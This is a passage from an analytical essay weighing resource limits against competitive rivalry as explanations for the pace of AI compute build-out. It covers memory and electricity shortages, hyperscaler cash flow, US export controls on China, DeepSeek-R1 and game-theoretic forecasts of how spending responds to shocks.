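Logic dies were a less strict limit in 2025 because AI chips used only about 12% of the advanced supply. An AI company that wanted more could outbid phone and laptop makers instead of waiting for a new factory. That gets harder as AI's share grows. The Decoder cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. The 12% covers several processes rather than one, so comparing it with these figures overstates how fast AI's share has grown.

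Shifting a quarter of the phone industry's 3-nanometre wafers to AI would supply enough logic dies for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors. But those processors would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is the binding constraint in late 2026.

Electricity is different because its scarcity varies by location. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' electricity use will grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030. That is about 14% a year. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025) estimates that data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI will account for less than a tenth of the growth in demand this decade.

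Data centres can severely strain local electricity supplies. They could account for nearly half of new electricity demand in the United States and Japan by 2030. In 2022 Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting new data centres unless they could generate their own power. A company facing a long wait for a grid connection can build elsewhere, or it can build its own gas plant, though it may then have to wait for turbines. Moving to another country doesn't avoid a shortage of HBM, so memory probably limits the whole industry's growth more than electricity does, even though electricity may delay a particular site.

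The quantity of minerals available is a less immediate limit. Van de Graaf cites IEA estimates that data centres will need over half a million tonnes of copper a year by 2030, about 2% of world demand. For gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, the share could exceed 10%. The greater danger is political, because China refines 80% to 90% of the world's gallium, silicon and rare earths and has already restricted some exports.

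### When the money runs short

The big cloud companies funded most of their early AI spending from operating cash flow. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing by 23%. If those trends continued, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

The actual results came close to this. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had $62 billion left after capital expenditure in the year to September 2026, compared with $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they brought in during the third quarter. Google and Meta reached that point earlier than Epoch AI's trends implied, which was early 2027 for Google and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. However, Google's quarter included a European fine and a large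 payment for inventory, and a single quarter isn't enough to establish a trend.

Suppose that the companies' cash flow and capital expenditure are both 100 this year, and that cash flow keeps growing by 23% a year and capital expenditure by 70%. After two years, they would bring in 151 and spend 289, so they would have to find 138 elsewhere. Without outside funding or savings, their spending could grow only as fast as their cash flow, by 23% a year.

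They can use their reserves, borrow or sell new shares. Some of Microsoft's rivals are already relying more on capital markets, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026). Meta has also brought in other investors for data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. It will pay 20% of the cost and rent the centres once they are ready. Frontier developers without a large older business need outside financing even more, as Anthropic's deferred rent and planned share sale show.

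Investors can slow the build-out before physical shortages do. Herrera reports that Meta's shares fell after it announced higher spending and negative cash flow. But by October there was little sign that a lack of money had forced the largest companies to cut back. All of them were still profitable, which makes borrowing easier, and Amazon told investors it could fund its plan.

The two limits also affect each other, because a shortage of memory can become a shortage of money. When memory prices triple, a company spends its cash faster without getting more compute, and the companies with the least cash run short first.

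### Why developers want more than they can get

Proponents of a resource explanation can cite all these shortages as evidence that supply sets the pace, and supply does limit how much developers can build. But a shortage shows only that buyers want more than suppliers can deliver, not why they want it.

Suppose three developers each want 100 units of compute but can get only 60. Some of that demand may be a response to a rival. As in the earlier test, removing the rival leaves prices and the available supply unchanged.

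| Wants for its own reasons | Wants because of a rival | Buys with the rival | Buys without the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 70 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

An outsider would see the same shortage in each case, but only the developer that wants 40 units for its own reasons would build less without its rival. The developer that wants 70 for its own reasons also wants more because of its rival, but the shortage prevents it from buying more. If supply rose to 100, that developer would buy all 100 with a rival and 70 without one. Rivalry might therefore start to affect the pace of building just when chips become easier to get.

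Microsoft said that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than frontier model companies, so most of its cloud demand doesn't come directly from companies racing to build the best model. But that revenue includes office software as well as AI. By the Yicai estimate, OpenAI alone supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, so the race could still be driving many of the orders for AI chips.

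### Buying before rivals do

Scarcity can also create a separate contest to order supplies early. Suppose two developers can each use 10 units of memory next year, each unit worth 1, but the supplier will have only 15. If both wait, or both order early, they share the 15 equally. If only one orders early, it gets all 10 and the other gets 5. Ordering early lowers a developer's payoff by 1, because it ties up money and the memory may be out of date when it arrives. The table lists the developer's payoff first.

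| | Rival waits | Rival orders early |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 7.5, 7.5 | 5, 9 |
| **Developer orders early** | 9, 5 | 6.5, 6.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Ordering early is better whatever the rival does, so both developers do it and end up with 6.5 instead of 7.5. They get no more memory than if they had both waited. The dilemma disappears once the supplier has 18 units or more, because a developer that waits then loses too little to justify the cost of ordering early.

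The developers here are rivals only because they want the same memory. There is no prize for building AGI first, and they may not even sell to the same customers. A developer alone in this market would wait to order, so the timing of its order depends on its rival. The shortage has therefore produced behaviour that fits an incentive-game explanation, even though a shortage looks like evidence for a resource explanation.

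Buyers may also order more than they need. In 1997 the operations researchers Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described how companies inflate their orders when they expect a supplier to ration its output. A developer that needs 10 units and expects to receive three-quarters of its order has a reason to order more than 13. If everyone does the same, the shortage looks larger than it is, and buyers may cancel some orders as soon as supply improves.

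Companies have made large commitments in advance. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Anthropic must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for compute between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses it. TrendForce (2026) describes AI competition as turning into "a supply chain arms race".

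A company could sign such contracts without thinking about rivals. Airlines, for example, buy fuel in advance because they fear the price will rise, and some recent long-term memory contracts limit future price increases. Early orders can also increase supply by giving a manufacturer the confidence to build a new factory. In that case, the game above is too pessimistic, because it fixes supply at 15 whatever the developers do.

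A developer might also buy chips to keep them from a rival. This would make sense if depriving the rival of a chip were worth more to the developer than the cost of buying and holding it. Large numbers of idle chips would be a sign of such hoarding, but Microsoft has been selling new capacity about as fast as it can get it. There is much better evidence that companies are securing their own supply than that they are hoarding chips to harm rivals.

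### Competition and the cost of energy

It might seem that developers in a race would care less about costs. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, describe how the opposite can happen. In their model, a developer chooses a capability x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the frontier. Leaving aside their distinction between renewable and fossil power, its profit is

θx^λ − ckx^(1+α)

Here θ is what customers would pay for frontier capability, and λ determines how quickly that value rises with capability. Energy costs c per unit, k is the energy needed at the frontier, and α determines how quickly energy use rises.

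If value rises at least as fast as energy use (λ ≥ 1 + α), the developer either builds at the frontier or doesn't build at all. A higher energy price has no effect until it eliminates the profit. If energy use rises faster than value, the developer may stop short of the frontier, and it then chooses less capability as energy becomes more expensive.

Gui and Dai then model two developers that choose their capabilities first and their prices second. Competition divides the market, so each developer has less to gain from frontier capability. It also makes each developer's revenue rise more slowly with capability. Both changes can make developers more sensitive to energy costs.

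A simpler example shows the effect of dividing the market. Suppose value rises in proportion to capability, energy use rises with the square of capability, and frontier energy costs 8 at first and then 10.

| | Capability when energy costs 8 | Capability when energy costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **One developer in a market worth 24** | 100% | 100% |
| **Two developers sharing a market worth 24** | 75% | 60% |
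| **Two developers sharing a market worth 48** | 100% | 100% |

The lone developer ignores the price rise because it can easily afford the frontier. Two developers sharing the same market can't, so each cuts back. If the market is worth twice as much, both go to the frontier despite the higher price. Gui and Dai also find that the outcome depends on market size. In one of their calibrated cases, both developers race to the frontier on partly fossil power once the market is worth more than about $170 billion. They consider a market that large plausible because American AI investment reached $286 billion in 2025, though investment is not the same as what customers will pay.

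In the model, rivalry and resource costs can strengthen each other's effects, so an analyst can't always separate their contributions. But electricity is probably too cheap to have much effect. In the earlier example of a $40,000 chip, it made up about 4% of the yearly cost, so doubling its price would add little. The argument applies better to the full cost of compute, which memory prices have raised a great deal. The model also assumes that a developer can always buy more fossil power at a fixed price, so it doesn't cover a company waiting years for a connection. It also leaves out any prize for arriving first, and such a prize could make developers ignore costs again.

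### Apple's decision to stay out

Neither explanation easily accounts for Apple's absence from the build-out. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, the years of very heavy technology investment come from fewer than half a dozen of more than 500 companies. The study also scored how deeply companies had built AI into their business. Since 2023, every member of the "Magnificent Seven", a group of giant American technology companies, has received the top score except Apple.

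If compute were profitable for any buyer, Apple should have bought a lot, since it could have rented out whatever it didn't need. Its lack of a large cloud business only partly explains why it didn't, because much smaller companies have entered that market. One of them, IREN, earned $200 million from AI cloud services in a single quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). But IREN also had to move its target of more than $4 billion a year into 2027, so entering isn't easy. A resource-based explanation therefore has to include the fact that the return on compute depends on what else a company has, such as cloud customers, skilled engineers or its own AI models.

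Apple has restrained its AI spending even though it competes with Google in phones, which counts against the idea that rivals' spending forces a company to respond. An incentive-game explanation can account for this only by changing the game to one like Doraszelski's, in which a firm that can copy cheaply lets others do the development.

Both accounts are plausible, but both explain Apple's choice after the fact. They differ on what would lead Apple to start building. If it has stayed out because it can use other companies' models cheaply, it should start when those companies raise their prices or refuse to sell to it. If it has stayed out because it can't earn enough from data centres, it should start when compute becomes cheaper or when it finds a product that needs much more compute.

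## Chips, electricity and rivalry between the United States and China

Rival countries, like rival companies, can have very different resources. The United States and China each treat the other as their main competitor in AI, but American companies can buy better chips and China adds electricity faster. If rivalry alone explained what they do, we would expect each country to match the other's efforts, whereas if resources mattered more, each would rely on the ones it had most of. With few chips, China would train models efficiently, publish their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others could run them on their own hardware, and concentrate on getting AI widely used.

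A country could also race as hard as it can with the inputs it has. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle 2026) describes a model in which the threat from an adversary leads a nation to expand its AI resources or damage the adversary's. Which resources it chooses depends partly on its natural advantages, such as cheap electricity or access to chip factories. The model contains no data, but it shows why countries using different methods could still be racing, so judging whether they are also requires looking at the size of each country's effort.

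### What each country has more of

The United States has a large lead over China in chips. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their sample in March 2025 and China about 15%. The sample covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, so the shares are rough. The United States also leads in private AI investment, with $109.1 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times as much as China, according to Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026) in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*.

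That comparison leaves out Chinese state money, such as a national AI fund of $8 billion, but including it would not bring China's spending up to the American level. The Chinese technology company Alibaba plans to spend $52 billion over three years, or about $17 billion a year, while Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion in 2025 alone, though not all of it on AI.

The claim about electricity also holds up. These are rounded figures from the two governments' energy agencies for 2025.

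| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Electricity used** | 4,200 terawatt-hours | 10,400 terawatt-hours |
| **Increase over 2024** | 100 terawatt-hours | 500 terawatt-hours |
| **Generating capacity added** | 53 gigawatts | 540 gigawatts |

China's increase in one year roughly equalled the electricity used by all the world's data centres. The last row exaggerates China's advantage, because most of its new capacity is solar and wind, which run well below their maximum much of the time.

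A country with plenty of electricity can make do with less efficient chips, but it still needs enough of them. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that a system of 384 chips from the Chinese company Huawei had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system and drew nearly four times the electricity, or about 2.3 times as much for the same work. In the earlier example of a chip that costs $16,000 a year to own and $700 to power, using 2.3 times the electricity would add only about $900 a year. China can easily afford that, but it also has to make the chips, which require high-bandwidth memory that is scarce everywhere.

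### Export controls since 2022

American policy causes part of China's chip shortage. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes the controls as expanding irregularly.

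| Date | Main change | Best Nvidia AI chip China could legally buy |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | First controls on advanced chips | A800, then H800 |
| **October 2023** | Stricter limits, which covered the H800 | H20 |
| **December 2024** | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | H20 |
| **April 2025** | Licence required for the H20 | None without a licence |
| **Summer 2025** | Government agrees to license the H20 | H20, with a licence |
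| **December 2025** | President Trump agrees to H200 sales | H200, with a licence |
| **November 2026** | Controls on remote access | H200, with a licence |

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

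The November rule, which took effect on the 19th, deals with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes such renting as a way around the existing restrictions. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

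"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that operate together count as one. Those already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now train their models in China and run them abroad for customers there. A few hundred chips can serve many customers but are too few to train a frontier model.

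### What the controls have achieved

Smuggling weakens the export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis now estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power draw of over 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That is about a million chips if each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into chip diversion through Singapore.

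Chinese models have stayed closer to the frontier than China's share of compute would suggest. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a country with a fifth of the compute would be a year behind if only compute mattered. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the best American models by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025. In 2026, downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed ones.

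Efficient training, smuggled and rented chips, and learning from published American work could all have narrowed the gap. Benchmark scores may also make the gap look smaller than it is, because a chip shortage limits how many experiments a developer can run and how many customers it can serve, and neither limit affects the score of its best model. Nobody knows how advanced Chinese AI would be without the controls, so these figures don't measure the controls' effect.

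American export controls on chips limit Chinese developers' compute but not American developers', so they resemble the one-sided change researchers use to test whether competitors react to each other. American companies' spending multiplied after the controls began, though a weaker China should have let them slow down if they were building mainly to stay ahead of it. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls, which gave every developer a new reason to build. American developers' closest rivals are also other American developers, whose chip supply the controls did not restrict.

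### The release of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known test of the controls came from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, a general language model. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that let anyone use or modify them, and charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1.

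DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export controls and could sell to China until October 2023. The H800 calculates as fast as the banned H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to the widely reported $5.6 million, which excludes earlier research, failed experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. SemiAnalysis estimated at the time that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, so it had substantial computing resources.

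Bakhtiarifard and colleagues compare V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a similar model from Meta that took 30.8 million hours to train on H100s, 11 times as many as V3. The main reason for the difference is that V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, also 11 times as many. American researchers had helped develop this design years before the export controls, so it wasn't a response to scarcity.

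Other parts of DeepSeek's work do look like a response to scarcity. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, which helped them make full use of the H800's slower connections. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

DeepSeek's open weights are weaker evidence for the resource explanation than its engineering is. Publishing weights helps a company with few chips because users can run the model on their own chips. But Meta published Llama's weights even though it had plenty of chips, and publishing can also help a trailing company in any country win users from the leader.

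### Why American spending rose

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion. Many investors evidently thought that efficient models would need fewer chips. The largest chip buyers went on to raise their capital expenditure, shown here in billions of dollars.

| | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025, in January or February | Plan for 2025, in October |
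|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 83 | About 100 | About 125 |
| **Google** | 52.5 | 75 | 91–93 |
| **Meta** | 39 | 60–65 | 70–72 |

At the start of the year, they planned to spend about 36% more in total than in 2024, and by October the planned increase had grown to about 65%. Microsoft had announced plans to spend $80 billion in its financial year to June 2025 before R1 appeared, and it kept to that plan.

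The incentive-game explanation is that American companies learned from R1 that a rival was closer than they had thought, so they spent more to stay ahead. The resource explanation is that they spent more because R1 made each unit of compute more useful. In the earlier investment example, doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles a company's spending on compute even when it has no rivals, because customers respond strongly to lower prices. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this argument on the day Nvidia's shares fell.

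Bakhtiarifard and colleagues describe how such a rebound can happen. A typical 80-token answer from a reasoning model needs about 800 tokens of hidden reasoning. Even if each token took a tenth of the energy it used to, the answer would take 10% more energy than it did without the reasoning. They credit DeepSeek's efficiency with starting the trend towards reasoning models, although OpenAI had released a version of o1 four months before DeepSeek released R1.

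Some of the increase was probably a response to neither. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, the day after R1's release, so they must have planned it earlier. Meta published its first budget for 2025 three days after that announcement. The increases between February and October could have been a response to R1, but cloud companies also reported more demand than they could meet. The spending is evidence against the investors' first guess, that customers would want little more AI when it became cheaper.

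To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know how much spending would have risen if an American university had published the same methods. Under a resource explanation, it would have risen almost as much as it did, but under an incentive-game explanation it would have risen less, because no company would have had a new competitor.

Rivalry from China seems to have changed what OpenAI released and when, and the evidence for this is better than for other reactions. Altman said it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January and let people without a subscription use it. In August it published the weights of two language models, which it had not done for any language model since 2019.

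### Whether China is racing to AGI

China's government wants to lead in AI, but it may not be racing to AGI. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, defines a racer as someone whose decisions about AI development are driven primarily by the goal of reaching AGI before others. It finds four premises behind the view that a country should race:

- AGI is feasible soon.
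- Whoever alone controls AGI will be able to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who gets that power.
- Somebody else is racing or will probably start.

The last two premises are common in Washington. The American government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

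China's main policies emphasise AI innovation and adoption more than AGI. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, but set no date for AGI. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets adoption targets, including for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. Chinese documents sometimes mention AGI, but the usual Chinese phrase for it can also mean general-purpose AI, so a translation can make a policy sound more ambitious than it is.

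Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite a 2025 study by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public statements nor the available evidence on investment showed China pursuing an AGI race. They argue that in a real race governments would invest far more in frontier models, talent would move less freely between countries, and developers would publish fewer of their best models.

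Chinese companies look more like racers, since Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal and Alibaba's chief executive called it his company's main objective in February 2025. They may still want AGI for its own sake or for the income rather than to win a race. But smuggling and foreign rentals on this scale show that Chinese buyers want far larger numbers of advanced chips than they can get legally at home.

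The Chinese government seems less eager for American chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the H200 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. In 2025, Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the weaker H20.

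A government that expected a decisive contest within two years would probably take every good chip it could get, while one that expected a long rivalry might accept slower AI development now to gain independence later. China's policy therefore looks like a reaction to the United States that is aimed more at securing chips than at reaching AGI quickly. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

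People can see the contest as decisive without believing that China is already racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" and that China was not out of the game. He thought that China could steal the leading models and might build power plants faster than the United States. If AGI would let one country dominate the rest, a rival that starts late could still be dangerous, and a secret programme would leave little public evidence. Bessent makes the less sweeping argument that American developers need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against Chinese models that attackers already use.

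*Against racing to AGI* replies that AGI might not bring domination, because rivals could steal a model or sabotage a data centre. It therefore lowers the value of racing alone, which gives a country these payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 3 | 1 |

The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking that is right, but with these payoffs a country never does worse by racing, and does better if there is any chance that its rival will race. The case for holding back therefore rests on the paper's other claim, that racing makes the rival more likely to race. For holding back to be better, racing would have to raise that chance by more than half. If the rival would race 40% of the time against a country that held back, for example, racing would have to raise this to over 60%. This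 threshold is only an illustration, because the payoffs are only meant to show which outcomes are better. But it shows that the dispute depends heavily on how China would respond to American restraint, which nobody has tested.

The public evidence so far favours Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading of the Chinese government. It is less reassuring about the future, because China has the electricity for a much faster build-out and its main shortage would be chips.

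### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under the second Trump administration in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. China was promoting open-source AI to the rest of the world at the same time, as Roytburg notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

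Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. On his return, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower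 commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two presidents' remaining disagreements. None of the announced agreements limits compute, model capability or the speed of development, and Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not reveal how far the other country's developers had got, which each government would need to know before agreeing to slow down.

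## How forecasts change with the explanation

Forecasts of how much compute developers will buy, or when they will build far more capable AI, require assumptions about rivals and supply. People who favour different explanations can still make the same forecast for next year, but they are more likely to disagree about unprecedented events, such as a leading developer dropping out.

### Two developers and a limited supply

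Suppose two developers each want to spend 60 plus 0.4 times what the other spends, as in Richardson's equation. The numbers are illustrative, and prices stay fixed, so spending also measures how much compute each developer gets. Both settle at 100, because 60 plus 0.4 times 100 is 100. If one disappears, the other spends 60.

If suppliers can deliver at most 80 to each developer, both spend 80, although each wants to spend 92. The other rows of the table change either the reaction coefficient or the supply.

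| Supply limit for each | Reaction coefficient | Each wants to spend | Each spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80** | 0.4 | 92 | 80 |
| **80** | 0.3 | 84 | 80 |
| **80** | 0.2 | 75 | 75 |
| **120** | 0.4 | 100 | 100 |

When the coefficient falls from 0.4 to 0.3, spending stays at 80 and each developer's unmet demand falls from 12 to 4. Spending doesn't fall until the coefficient drops below 0.25. So while supply is the binding constraint, weaker rivalry first shortens queues and lowers prices, and a forecaster who counted only installed chips would miss the change.

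The same shortage would fit a resource explanation. If each developer instead wants 92 regardless of what its rival does, each still gets 80 and has an unmet demand of 12.

| | Each responds to its rival | Each wants 92 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **Supply limit of 80** | 80 | 80 |
| **Limit rises to 90** | 90 | 90 |
| **Limit rises to 120** | 100 | 92 |
| **Limit stays at 80, but the rival leaves** | 60 | 80 |

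The game-theoretic and resource-based explanations give the same forecast for current conditions and for a modest increase in the supply of resources. Their forecasts differ after a large increase because, in the game-theoretic explanation, developers want more resources once their rivals have more. The forecasts differ most when a rival leaves.

### Five shocks

The next table adds speed and safety effort. It covers developers that stay in business and keep working, and assumes supply isn't tight enough to hide their response.

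| Shock | Explanation | Spending | Speed | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A leading rival exits** | Incentive-game | Falls as contracts run out | Usually slows | Usually rises |
| | Resource | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| **Chip or power prices double** | Incentive-game | Falls less if the prize for winning is large | Slows less if the prize is large | Falls, to protect speed |
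| | Resource | Falls if customers are sensitive to price | Slows | Falls with the budget |
| **One developer pauses** | Incentive-game | Changes little at first | Changes a little, in either direction | Rises if rivals slow down |
| | Resource | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| **A verified limit binds all** | Incentive-game | Falls if developers bought compute to race | Slows, with little resistance | Rises |
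| | Resource | Moves towards serving customers | Slows, with strong resistance | Rises if compute is left over |
| **Returns on compute fall** | Incentive-game | Falls less if the prize is large | Slows less if the prize is large | Falls, to protect speed |
| | Resource | Falls | Slows | Falls with the budget |

A rival's exit would be the most informative of these shocks. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lengthens the period he studies from 18 months to 27.7 months and lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 53%. But a rival's exit doesn't slow development under every incentive-game explanation. In the example based on *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two developers might both pace at a hazard rate at which one alone would race.

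Falling returns are a much poorer test of which explanation is right. Suppose they reduce what each developer wants for its own reasons by a sixth. Developers who respond to each other then start from 50 instead of 60 and settle at 83 each, down from 100. Developers who wanted 100 regardless of their rivals would also cut back to 83. The forecasts differ only if there is a prize that doesn't depend on customers, such as the power that might come from building AGI first.

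Higher prices are a weak test for the same reason. In the earlier investment example, where customers respond strongly to price, doubling the cost of compute halves a developer's spending even though the developer has no rivals. Doubling only the price of electricity would reduce spending much less.

If one developer pauses, the effect on the others is probably small on either explanation. In Gan's model, a developer that follows the common rule alone achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that would result if all three followed it. But even on a resource explanation, a pause by the leader could slow the companies behind it, because the leader's work is one of their inputs. This effect has little to do with incentives. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to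 learn from and less to steal.

A country with far more compute may also lose little by pausing. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a research lead of a few months. Training compute has recently grown fivefold each year, and at that rate a ninefold advantage equals about 16 months of growth. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States can't. If four American developers split their country's compute equally, each would have only 2.25 times China's total, which equals about six months of growth.

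Under either explanation, a limit on every developer would slow research, but what developers did with the rest of their compute would depend on why they compete. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. A company that wanted compute for its income could therefore keep buying chips under the limit, while one that had bought them mainly to win the race would have less reason to.

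One estimate is that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. Gan also considers a common rule that can delay the finish by no more than a year. The best such rule still leaves a 47% chance of disaster, far more than a rule with no limit on the delay.

Spending would respond slowly to any of these shocks. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a very large data centre usually takes one to three years to build, and Meta's Hyperion should take four or five. If a rival left tomorrow, a developer might keep paying for a data centre for years just because construction had already started.

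### How long the leaders can outgrow supply

Epoch AI bases its forecast of a slowdown in compute growth mainly on supply. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%, and the five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half.

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. A developer can keep growing faster than the total only by taking a larger share of it. In an example from Epoch AI, two leaders start with a combined 20% of the world's compute. If these growth rates continue, their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five.

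The next table starts from the same 20% and varies the growth rates.

| Leaders' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Time until the leaders use 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **4 times** | 3 times | 4.8 years |
| **3.5 times** | 3 times | 9.0 years |
| **4 times** | 2.5 times | 2.9 years |
| **3 times** | 3 times | Never |

The argument that the leaders will run out of room to grow doesn't depend on why they are growing, so people who hold either explanation can accept it. But the explanation affects what happens if a rival drops out. If rivalry drives part of the fourfold growth, the remaining leader would grow more slowly and run out of room later, whereas if customer demand drives all of it, the date would hardly change. Under either explanation, a worse chip shortage would make the date earlier. More developers competing for the same compute would also make it earlier, because five developers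 that start with nearly half of the world's compute have much less left to take.

Epoch AI mostly cites reasons that fit a resource explanation. Fast-growing revenue and funding let OpenAI and Anthropic buy more compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI thinks the two companies are the most likely cause of an increase of about 30% in AI chip rental prices by May. In the two-developer example, unmet demand would raise prices this way whether it came from customers or rivals.

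Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if the world's total does too. Epoch AI calculates that capital expenditure would then have to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. If it only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of GATE's figure for world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

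But it doesn't predict that progress will stop. Even with constant spending, the stock of compute would keep growing for years, chips would keep improving, and developers could still train new models.

### From compute to capability

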